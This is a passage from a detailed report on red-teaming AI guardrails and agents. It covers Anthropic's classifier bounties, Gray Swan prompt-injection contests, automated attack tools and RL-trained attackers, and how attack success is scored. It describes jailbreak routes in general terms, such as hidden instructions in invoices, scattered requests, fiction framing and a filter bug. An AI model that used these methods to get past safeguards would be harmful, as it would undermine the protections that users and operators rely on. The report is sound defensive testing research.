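None of the 113 reports contained valid answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six at the half-marks standard. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five. Many of the best scores came from exploiting the marking, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain the right keywords.

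One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The team found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag. They blamed the deployment software and did not count the report as a break of the classifier. That is reasonable for a company testing whether its classifier works, but a bank testing whether customers can get forbidden answers would count it as a break.

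The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. The bounty showed that a very strict filter is hard to beat, but not whether a usable one would be. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it with automated attacks.

### The public demonstration and later versions

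In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a Claude model guarded by classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Four participants cleared all eight levels, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

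Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated persistent attackers and updated the classifiers.

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had compared four later systems. They called an attack a "high-risk" break if it got more than five of eight questions answered at the half-marks standard. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier tests.

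| System | Effort | Breaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, first bounty | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | Four entrants cleared all levels, one with a universal jailbreak | Not published |
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk, of which 4 answered all eight questions | 0.073% |
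| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk, of which 1 answered all eight | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk, none answering all eight | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 high-risk, not answering all eight | 0.050% |

The drop in refusals from 44% to a small fraction of 1% is the clearest result in the table. The later filters are practical to use and still take skilled people many hours to break. The refusal figures in the last four rows come from live traffic, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.38-point increase, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations.

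The ranking among the newest systems is less certain. Testers found one high-risk break in 198,000 queries to the production system. At the two-filter system's rate of 0.00878 per thousand queries, that many queries would produce about 1.7 breaks on average, so testers could easily have found only one even if the production system were no better than the two-filter system.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It gave testers practice questions with marking schemes, replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and shifted rewards towards universal attacks. The practice material and larger prize should have made breaks easier to find, which counts in the newer systems' favour. The effect of the new questions is harder to guess because questions differ a lot in difficulty. In the first bounty, four reports had a passing answer to the hardest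 question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest.

### Public contests on agents

Anthropic's testers were trying to extract text, whereas entrants in contests on agents, which are AI systems that use tools, try to make the system take an action. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, a medical clerk's assistant had to keep other patients' records private. An automated judge marked each submission, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

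More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions when attackers typed to the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it read. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The two kinds of attack used different scenarios, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. Even so, the results suggest that our bank should worry more about instructions hidden in the plumber's invoice than about customers who try to talk the assistant into a bad payment.

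*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest on hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it triggered a harmful action and left no trace of it in the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, so a real outside attacker would probably succeed less often.

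The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally ran in front of their models. The contest therefore measured the models' own resistance. Its results indicate how much a guardrail would have to catch, but not how effective one would be.

Newer rounds are closer to deployed systems. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, Arena, with IPI Black, a $300,000 competition on hidden instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and new scenarios came out weekly until 2 November. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that every model on the public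 Arena has guardrails. Developers who want an unguarded model tested can use a private arena, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's community still has about 15,000 members, but keeping them interested takes a lot of work. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the strongest performers to join paid testing projects. The rules require a person to direct any AI agent used in the contest, and Gray Swan bars entrants who ignore an agent that misbehaves.

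### Microsoft's outside alliance

Contest participants are self-selected and may not speak Bengali or know how fraudsters operate in Lagos. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) makes a similar argument about internal teams, stating that many of the most serious failures involve specialist knowledge, languages or regional context that no single company team can fully reproduce. Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 to address this gap.

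One half of EXTRA consists of unrestricted gifts from Microsoft to 18 university labs on six continents. The labs choose their own research and do not have to produce any particular result. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*, reports that the University of Washington received the same amount for a lab that studies the social side of AI safety.

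The other half is a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's red team on particular jobs. This half matters more to anyone judging Microsoft's products. The gifts may lead to better test methods in a few years, and it helps that the labs are free to publish unwelcome findings, but $25,000 does not buy much testing. Microsoft did not say how many specialists it would recruit, what it would pay them or what they would be allowed to publish. The bank's own scope applies the same idea on a smaller scale by including native speakers and fraud specialists.

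### Hours to the first break

The time testers take to break a system is a natural summary of a human test, because it is easy to understand and relates to how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours for a universal jailbreak.

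"Hours to first break" can mean the successful tester's hours or the combined hours of all testers. Suppose that testers find one break per 1,000 hours of attacking on average, however they divide the work. One person working alone would need about 1,000 hours to find the first break, while 50 people working in parallel would need about 20 hours each. The system is equally strong in both cases, but the successful tester's own hours fall as more people take part.

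In testing of Anthropic's production system, the tester who found the one high-risk break reported 30 hours of work, while the whole programme took about 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues warn that discovery times depend heavily on the amount of testing, and they use breaks per thousand queries as their main measure. But an automated tool can make this rate look better by sending thousands of poor queries. A good report gives the total hours and the total queries, including those of testers who found nothing.

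The testers' skill can completely change a test's result, as when outside experts found the universal jailbreaks that Anthropic's bounty had missed. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate effect on their contest's results. Five families of attack worked with little change across several scenarios, and four of them each came from a single entrant, so the models would have looked safer if those people had not taken part.

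The time needed for a jailbreak also depends on the tester's access and the type of harm. A tester who receives practice questions, marking schemes and instant grades will need fewer hours than a criminal who has none of these. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the UK institute's red team says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The bank therefore can't assume that a jailbreak for fraud would take as long as an AI company reports for weapons.

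Cash rewards can affect how hard testers try and when they stop. In the public demonstration, Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, and the first full success came on the sixth. It might have come anyway, since people had been practising all week. Still, a system's survival is weak evidence of robustness if testers had nothing to win. Sharma and colleagues note that testers earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so some might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to continue. The later bounty added a small bonus for fuller answers.

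Willison (2025) objected to the first bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic chose this focus because an amateur trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so answers to only a few questions are much less useful than answers to all of them. The later "high-risk" category partly addresses Willison's objection by counting attacks that fall short of universal. Anthropic's argument is good for weapons but poor for a bank, where a single payment to a thief is a loss. The bank should separately measure the time to the first unauthorised payment and the time to the first leaked record.

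### What people find that automation misses

Automated attacks are easy to repeat, and Anthropic used them to test its improved classifiers, but they mostly cover weaknesses that someone has already thought of. Cunningham and colleagues advise regular human red teaming as well, because a team that relies only on artificial tests can tune its filters to those tests and miss other attacks.

For example, an automated test that checked only whether the classifier had flagged the text would have recorded a success despite the 128-token error. The person who reported the break was looking at what appeared on the screen. Cunningham and colleagues found more than one such bug during development and testing, and concluded that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement.

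Human testers also notice how the parts of a system interact. Additional testing of Anthropic's separate input and output filters revealed attacks that scattered a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble. Both filters worked as intended, but neither checked the input and output together. These attacks, along with coded answers, led Anthropic to adopt the filter that reads the whole exchange. Once a person has thought of such an attack, a program can produce thousands of variations.

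Human and automated testing increasingly overlap, though. The UK institute's testers use their own algorithms, and some of Anthropic's testers used other language models to help write attacks. The advantage of involving people is that they can decide that the test itself is checking for the wrong things.

### Cost, repeatability, selection and harm to testers

Human testing is expensive, though the prizes cost less than one might expect. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. The 2025 agent contest paid about $2.80 in prizes per successful attack. These figures exclude staff, computing and the platform, and they are low partly because most entrants win little or nothing. For the bank, the main cost would be the labor of checking reports. In Anthropic's first bounty, 28 of the 113 reports were removed from the count because they were invalid, off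 topic or replaced by a resubmission.

A more serious objection is that a test by a crowd can't be repeated exactly, because the same people will have learned from the first test and different people will have different ideas. Many successful attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them against the same models. The best remedy is to save every successful attack and run it several times, so that at least this part of the test is repeatable. Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 attacks from their contest for this purpose. But saved attacks go out of date, so Gray Swan keeps holding new rounds.

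Volunteers aren't a random sample of attackers either. Anthropic screened its applicants for ethics, which is sensible but removes the people most like real attackers. This matters a great deal for estimating how often real attacks will succeed, but less for finding out whether a capable person can break the system at all, because one success by anyone proves that. Selection by credentials has a different problem, as the Melbourne lawyer shows. An open first round followed by invitations to the best performers avoids some of that problem.

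Testing can also harm the testers. Someone who attacks a filter for violent or sexual material has to read whatever gets through, so more skilled testers read more of it. The bank's testers will mostly see fraud scripts, but customers also write to banks about debt, abusive partners and suicide, so realistic test conversations may be distressing. Testers should know this before they agree to take part, and they should be able to refuse a topic without losing pay. Limits on daily hours and access to counselling both help, though contest entrants are less likely than employees to have counselling.

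Some of the danger comes from the task rather than the content. Anthropic chose target questions whose answers would not be hazardous, so a successful tester did not come away with instructions for making a weapon. The bank's invented customers and dummy payments serve the same purpose. Prizes also put pressure on testers, because someone who has spent 30 unpaid hours on unpleasant material has a strong reason to continue. The bank should pay by the hour for testing the most distressing categories.

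## Automated attack generation

The bank's scope allows 20,000 automated attempts, far more than four testers could type in ten days. The programs that make these attempts range from a script that replays a stored list to a language model trained to beat one guardrail, but nearly all have the same four parts. An attack source supplies the messages, a connector sends them to the system under test and collects the replies, a scorer determines whether each attack worked, and a log keeps the record.

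### One probe from source to log

Suppose the bank wants to know whether one customer can get another's details out of the assistant. The testers use garak, a free scanner. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* explains how the parts fit together, though it calls the module that supplies attacks a "probe" and a single try an "attempt".

The attack source chooses a request for another customer's account number. The connector logs in to the assistant, sends the request, and waits and retries if the service is busy. It collects five replies by default, because a message that fails once may succeed the next time. The scorer searches the replies for the invented customers' account numbers and finds one in two of the five. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool logs the attempt when the replies arrive and again after scoring, and lists successful attempts in a separate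 "hit log". The results screen shows acceptable replies out of the total, so this probe appears as 3/5. The attack success rate is 40%, but a reader could mistake the 3/5 for a 60% success rate.

The connector is easy to misconfigure without noticing. garak can attack a bare model or a full application, and if the testers give it the model's address instead of the app's, the attacks never reach the bank's filters. A scorer that searches for leaked numbers may also record an outage as a pass, because it finds none in an empty reply. The log should therefore list errors separately from passes.

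### From stored lists to trained attackers

The simplest attack source is a fixed library of messages that people have already written. Like a benchmark, it is easy to rerun and useful for comparisons, but it cannot adapt to the guardrail. A general library may also not cover the bank's rules. Srivastava and colleagues use a banking chatbot to illustrate why test messages must match the application's subject. A library of questions about weapons could give the bank an attack success rate near zero even if its filter for investment advice failed every time.

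Systematic variation changes the form of each stored message while keeping its purpose, for example by translating it, rewording it, or putting it in a Word document or an image. This tests whether a filter has learned what a request means or only how such requests usually look. The number of calls grows quickly. Fifty requests in four languages and three input types, with five replies to each version, require 3,000 calls to the assistant. Because these calls still test only fifty ideas, their number is a poor measure of how thorough the test was.

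A language model can imitate a persistent customer by revising its attack after each refusal. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes the attack, the target replies and another model grades the reply. If the attack fails, the attacking model can receive the earlier exchange and try again. Promptfoo, which makes a popular open-source testing tool of the same name, describes in *Architecture* a loop that continues until an attack works or the attempts run out.

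This method produces adaptive attacks without a human operator, but each attempt requires a call to all three models, and attempts on the same scenario must run in sequence. Stopping at the first success saves money but shows testers only one way past the guardrail. The attacking model may also refuse to write attacks. If the program forwards that refusal to the assistant as though it were an attack, the test credits the guardrail with stopping an attack that was never made.

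The revising model usually starts afresh with each new scenario. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) keeps what it has learned, because each batch of results changes its weights and makes successful kinds of attack more likely. Testing with such an attacker shows how the guardrail might hold up against someone who specialised in beating it. The computing required is manageable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports 70 training steps in four hours. The number of calls to the target can be a bigger problem. Tava's experiments at Microsoft, reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), generated 36,864 training attacks per run, nearly twice the bank's whole allowance.

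### The Commonwealth Bank's training loop

A smaller training run can fit within the allowance. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik et al., 2026) describes a loop that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses to attack a financial-services guardrail. The attacker is an open-weight OpenAI model that someone else had altered to refuse less.

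Each round begins with four goals, which might include getting the assistant to recommend a particular investment. The attacker writes 12 attacks for each goal, making 48 attempts. The program sends them to the target, and a scorer gives each result a compliance score c between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the target kept to the policy. A score below 0.25 counts as a break. The attacker's reward is

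r = 1 − c.

The program then discards failed measurements and near-duplicate attacks, updates the attacker once, and starts the next round with the new version. Fifty rounds come to 2,400 attempts.

The update doesn't use the raw reward, because some goals are much easier than others. A reward of 0.5 might be poor on an easy goal and excellent on a hard one. The program therefore compares each attack with the other attacks on the same goal:

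A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1),

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result, A, is called the advantage. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely.

If nine of the 12 attacks on a goal earn a reward of 0.1 and three earn 0.5, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The three better attacks therefore get an advantage of about +1.1 and the other nine about −0.4. None of the 12 breaks the policy, since a break requires a reward above 0.75, but the attacker still learns which approach got closer.

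If all 12 attacks earn the same reward, whether 0.1 or 0.9, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The update then has nothing to increase or decrease, because the group doesn't show which attack was better. Liu and colleagues drop any group whose standard deviation is below 0.001. For groups just above that limit, the 0.1 in the formula prevents division by a tiny σ from turning trivial differences in score into large advantages.

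If nearly every attack on a strong guardrail fails outright, most groups contain only failures and the attacker barely improves. A flat training curve may therefore reflect a lack of feedback as much as a good defence. Tava rewarded only complete successes, and the share of groups with differing rewards rose from 39% at the start of training to 89% by the end.

Liu and colleagues use graded scores partly to avoid this problem. They also begin with detailed goals and introduce vaguer ones as the attacker starts to succeed. If the model has an input filter, their design can give partial reward for getting past the filter, even if the model then refuses. Otherwise blocked and refused messages would receive the same reward, and the attacker would get no signal of progress.

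The loop can also use different scorers for different faults. A text match can detect a leaked system prompt, and a simple check for refusals lets the attacker search for over-blocking. Any scorer's errors become part of the training, and much of the paper concerns false successes that would have rewarded the attacker for failed attacks. The published results compare scorers, which is useful for describing the method, but they don't estimate how often attacks would succeed against the bank's deployed guardrail.

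### When one tactic crowds out the rest

Liu and colleagues warn that a tactic that works can crowd out other approaches. Tava measured this effect by training an attacker against a small model that also learned from the attacks. Tava converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between attacks written for the same forbidden request. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's average gave the share of variety that remained.

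After 24 updates, the attacks in three separate runs had lost 37% to 39% of their variety, and the share of near-duplicates had risen from under 5% to between 13% and 21%. Over the same updates, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%. Given eight tries, the attacker succeeded on every request in the test panel. A report that gave only success rates would have shown steady improvement and omitted the loss of variety.

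Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals, such as the bank's "novelist", made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. A bank that filtered these requests could remove more than half of the recorded successes while learning very little about the rest.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. The attacks also grew longer, which by itself tends to reduce the measured distance. Adjusted for length, the loss was about 30%. Tava also stopped training after seeing interim results. But the decline appeared in all three runs and for nearly every request, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

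In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) froze the defender in one run to test whether attacks become less varied because the defender learns to refuse old ones, leaving fewer that work. Variety fell sooner with the frozen defender, to about 50% after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the defender kept learning. By update 24 the two runs were almost level. A more likely cause is a reward based only on success. In the first 12 updates, attacks that resembled earlier successful ones succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks, which gives an attacker trained on that reward good reason to repeat itself. However, there was only one run of each kind, and Tava does not name a single cause.

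The same experiment suggests that removing duplicates can leave repetitive attacks in place. In two of the runs, more than 80% of late attacks began with the same four words, but a measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed because the rest of the wording still differed. The Commonwealth Bank team removes near-duplicates with MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much text two messages share, and it could plausibly miss this kind of repetition too.

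Testers can also measure variety by coverage, the share of techniques on a starting list that produced at least one success. *AutoPI* (2026), a system that tests agents for prompt injection, reports this measure. It labels each attack by what the text contains, not by the technique the attacking model was told to use. Coverage tends to rise with the number of successes, so the paper compares attackers on equal-sized samples.

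Coverage does not show whether one technique dominates. Say that 20 prompt injections worked against the bank's assistant: 18 through invoices, one through an email and one through a web page. Coverage of the three routes is 100%, exactly as it would be if the successes were split 7, 7 and 6. *ASPIRE* (2026), another system for testing agents, uses the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories:

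D = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of successes in category k. The lopsided set scores 1 − (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.185, and the even one scores 0.665. ASPIRE applies its measures to the consequence of an attack and the method of injection as well as the source, since an attacker may use many routes to cause one kind of damage.

A count by category is useful only if its list of categories is good. Embedding distance needs no list but changes with text length, so it makes sense to report both. In Tava's third run, for example, the successes ended up fairly evenly spread over four families, but the attacks had lost as much variety, measured by embedding distance, as those in the run where one family supplied 79% of the successes.

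The obvious remedy is to reward novelty, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* includes a novelty reward based on embeddings. A simpler option for a bank that doesn't train its own attacker is to reserve part of its 20,000 attempts for each attack family and move on once a family has produced enough examples for a fix.

### Tests for assistants that act

Unlike a chatbot test, which can end with the reply, an agent test has to cover the whole task, because the agent might not make a bad payment until the fifth step.

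To test the bank's assistant, testers would build a simulated environment with a dummy ledger, an inbox and some uploaded documents. They would plant an instruction in the plumber's invoice to do something harmless and easy to recognise, such as adding a made-up code to the payment reference. They would then ask the assistant to pay the invoice, let it take as many steps as it needs, and check the ledger for the code. Nobody would have to judge the tone of a reply, because the result depends only on whether the code is there.

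The main tools support such tests in different ways. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, can send an attack somewhere other than a model. Microsoft's example is a storage account that another system reads later, which is how the invoice would reach the assistant. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists tests for coding agents that plant secrets, called "canaries", outside the agent's permitted workspace and check whether the agent reads them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* describes how to run an agent in a sealed-off container and limit its messages, tokens, time and cost.

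If the limit is so tight that the run ends before the assistant opens the invoice, the ledger will contain no code and the result will look like a pass. Testers should therefore confirm that the assistant finished the ordinary task. They should also run the task with a clean invoice to make sure the code appears only when someone has planted it. After every attempt, they should restore the environment so that a changed ledger or saved note doesn't affect the next one.

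A successful attack with the harmless instruction shows that the assistant follows instructions in documents, which is worth fixing, but it doesn't prove that a thief could get money. An assistant that would add a code to a payment reference might not send £240 to a stranger, because its refusal training or the payment check would stop the transfer. The bank can follow up successful attacks by attempting transfers on the dummy ledger.

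### garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and Inspect

These four open-source tools overlap, but their makers built them for different jobs. The table follows their documentation in late 2026.

| Tool | Maker | Main purpose | Where the attacks come from | Worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model or application for many known kinds of failure | More than 190 probes, some fixed and some adaptive | Five replies to each prompt by default |
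| PyRIT | Microsoft's AI red team and outside contributors | Building custom attacks from interchangeable parts; also has a scanner and an interface for human testers | Stored datasets, converters that vary them, and attacks over several turns | Two teams using PyRIT may have run very different tests |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing an application while developers build it | Plugins write attacks for a given risk, and strategies vary or revise them | Five tests per plugin by default, in English |
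| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | Running evaluations, including long tasks for agents | More than 200 ready-made evaluations, or whatever the tester writes | One built-in grader uses the model under test unless told otherwise |

The two fives in the table count different things. garak sends one message five times, which shows how consistent the assistant is, while promptfoo writes five different messages for each risk. Neither is enough for the bank's scope, which requires ten tries per scenario and four languages.

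Garak is the natural choice for a first broad scan. Promptfoo is better for testing the bank's own rules, because it generates attacks from the testers' description of the assistant's purpose and a written policy. PyRIT suits a team with programmers who want to build an unusual attack, such as one delivered through a document store. Inspect is the most convenient for testing agents, but the bank would have to supply its own attacks or adapt a published evaluation.

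### Who owns the tester

OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in companies. The deal has gone through, and Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI, with its code still open source. In June, OpenAI (2026) recommended promptfoo to users of its Evals product, which it was closing. OpenAI also offers enterprise customers a managed testing service (*Red teaming*).

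If the bank's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, one company may now supply the model, the attacks and the grader. OpenAI has an interest in how its own products score, though there is no sign that it has weakened the tests. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting a diverse range of models, and anyone can read the published code. Even if OpenAI acts in good faith, an attacking model and a target from the same developer may share blind spots.

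Open code also gives less protection than it seems to, because some of the work happens on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo promises on its project page that prompts never leave the user's machine during evaluations. According to its *Data Handling and Privacy*, however, red teaming sends the application's purpose, the test prompts and the target's replies to the company for generation and grading, unless the user has set up their own model access. Using an OpenAI key moves that work to the user's own OpenAI account, which improves privacy but not independence. The finance plugins and the test for indirect prompt injection, which are among the tests a bank needs most, run only on Promptfoo's servers unless the customer buys the on-premises version.

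The bank can choose a grader from another company, which promptfoo allows, and rerun a sample of attacks with a different tool. It should also keep its own attacks and raw logs so that it doesn't have to start again if it changes tools. Similar caution applies to NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both supply guardrails as well as the tools for testing them. PyRIT, for example, can use Microsoft's content filter as a scorer, so a bank that also used that filter as its guardrail would be checking the filter's decisions with the filter itself.

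## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate depends on the scorer as well as the guardrail. A scorer can inflate the rate by counting polite refusals as successful attacks, or understate it by missing paraphrased leaks. The bank's staff can't read the replies to 20,000 automated attempts, so the bank needs machine scorers and a way to find out how often they are wrong.

### Exact checks

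The clearest way to decide whether an attack succeeded is to check a fact, such as whether a planted account number appears in the reply or a transfer to the attacker's account appears in the tool calls. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, combines true-or-false checks of this kind. It scores the attack separately from the user's task, because an agent can pay a plumber's bill correctly and also send money to the attacker. If the outcome is free text, such as the body of an email, a program extracts that text and gives only that text, without the rest of the run, to a language model. The model answers one yes-or-no question about it three times, and the majority answer decides the result.

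Exact-match checks rarely raise false alarms, but they miss paraphrased leaks. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports on 200 hand-labeled outputs from AI agents. Sensitive information had leaked in 100 of them, and exact matching found 88 of those 100.

Checks on tool calls can also be too strict. Suppose the invoice persuades our assistant to pay a thief, but the assistant gets a digit of the account number wrong. *Render Before Reading* (2026) has a strict rule that counts this attack as a failure because the details are wrong, and a relaxed rule that counts it as a success because the assistant tried to pay. The bank should keep both counts, since the strict one better reflects money lost and the relaxed one shows how often a document can divert the assistant. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly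 on strict checks, and argues that such checks understate attack success.

### Scorers that read the reply

Often, testers can't tell whether an attack succeeded by checking a simple fact. For example, whether a reply helps with cheque fraud depends on its meaning, so a person or an automated grader has to read it.

The easiest method is to search the response for refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if there are none. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested a common list of 37 phrases that includes "I'm sorry", "cannot" and "never". With this list, a fraud guide that tells readers never to use their home address counts as a refusal, and a chocolate cake recipe that contains none of the phrases counts as a successful attack.

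A safety classifier used to score attacks has the same blind spots it has as a guardrail. OpenAI's Moderation service, for example, has no category for misinformation. A language-model judge can apply whatever criterion the tester writes, but it also makes mistakes. Microsoft's red team switched from phrase matching to language-model judges, and Song (2026) reports in *Scoring Scorers* that these judges could misjudge off-topic replies and harmful content surrounded by disclaimers.

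Human labels are the usual reference for whether an attack succeeded, but people are slow and not perfectly consistent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator labelled 124 replies a second time and gave 115 of them the same label as before.

Scorers also disagree because some measure whether the model did what the attacker wanted, while others measure whether the reply could cause harm. A confident but useless method for forging cheques meets the first criterion but is unlikely to cause harm. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used web searches to check whether the steps in "successful" replies would work. On three of four public benchmarks, this method reclassified between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes as invalid. It still accepted 42% of 154 replies that models had deliberately made wrong, though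 five other methods accepted 57% to 96%.

A bank testing a filter should probably count the useless method as a break, because a filter that lets it through would probably let through a working one. Wu and colleagues offer their check as a supplement to scoring by policy.

### Eight scorers on the same replies

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported attack success rates, but only five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the scoring model.

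The team then ran eight scorers from those papers on the same replies. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two attacks. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string to the request. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies to GCG without seeing the scorers' verdicts and found 48 successes.

| Scorer | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Missed, of 48 successes | False alarms, of 992 failures |
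|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| Judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| Judge, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| Judge, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
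| Judge, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest attack success rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from scoring the same Llama-3 replies. Llama-2 was the weaker model under the HarmBench classifier and Llama-3 was weaker under OpenAI Moderation, but the human labels show little difference between them. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which processes the reply without the request, wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 replies, nearly all of them refusals that mentioned things like bombs. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the models measured with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant.

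The judge with a 1–5 scale and no criteria gives the right overall success rate, 4.6%, but only because its errors cancel out. It counts 16 failed attacks as successes, a third of the successes it reports, and misses 16 attacks that worked. That might be good enough for reporting the overall rate, but engineers who worked from its list would investigate the failed attacks and miss the successful ones it left out.

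All eight scorers gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly always that the attack had failed. The 112 replies on which they disagreed contained 39 of the 48 successes. A scorer can therefore agree with people on most replies and still be unreliable on the disputed ones, which include most of the successful attacks.

The study has important limits. One person supplied all the labels, using a rule written after a pilot round, and another annotator might have labelled some responses differently. The requests were in English and came from one collection, both models were old, and all four judges were GPT-4o with different prompts. Llama Guard 3 ran without its usual list of harm categories. The other attack switched off the models' tendency to refuse, and nobody labelled its results by hand, though every scorer rated it far more successful than GCG. The exact error rates may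 not apply to a modern banking assistant, but the disagreement between scorers is hard to dismiss because they all scored the same text.

### Correcting the success rate

Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 of the 1,040 replies as successful attacks, including 45 of the 48 real successes and 20 false alarms. Using its flags would put the success rate at 6.3%, compared with 4.6% using the labels. It misjudged only 23 replies in total, but about 31% of its flags were wrong because failed attacks were so much more common than successes that even a small error rate on them produced many false alarms.

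If the scorer's error rates are known, testers can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the scorer catches, here 45/48 = 0.9375. Specificity is the share of failures that it correctly passes, here 972/992 = 0.9798. Real successes and false alarms both contribute to the observed rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

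true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For Llama Guard 3 it gives

(0.0625 + 0.9798 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.9798 − 1) = 0.0423 / 0.9173 = 0.046.

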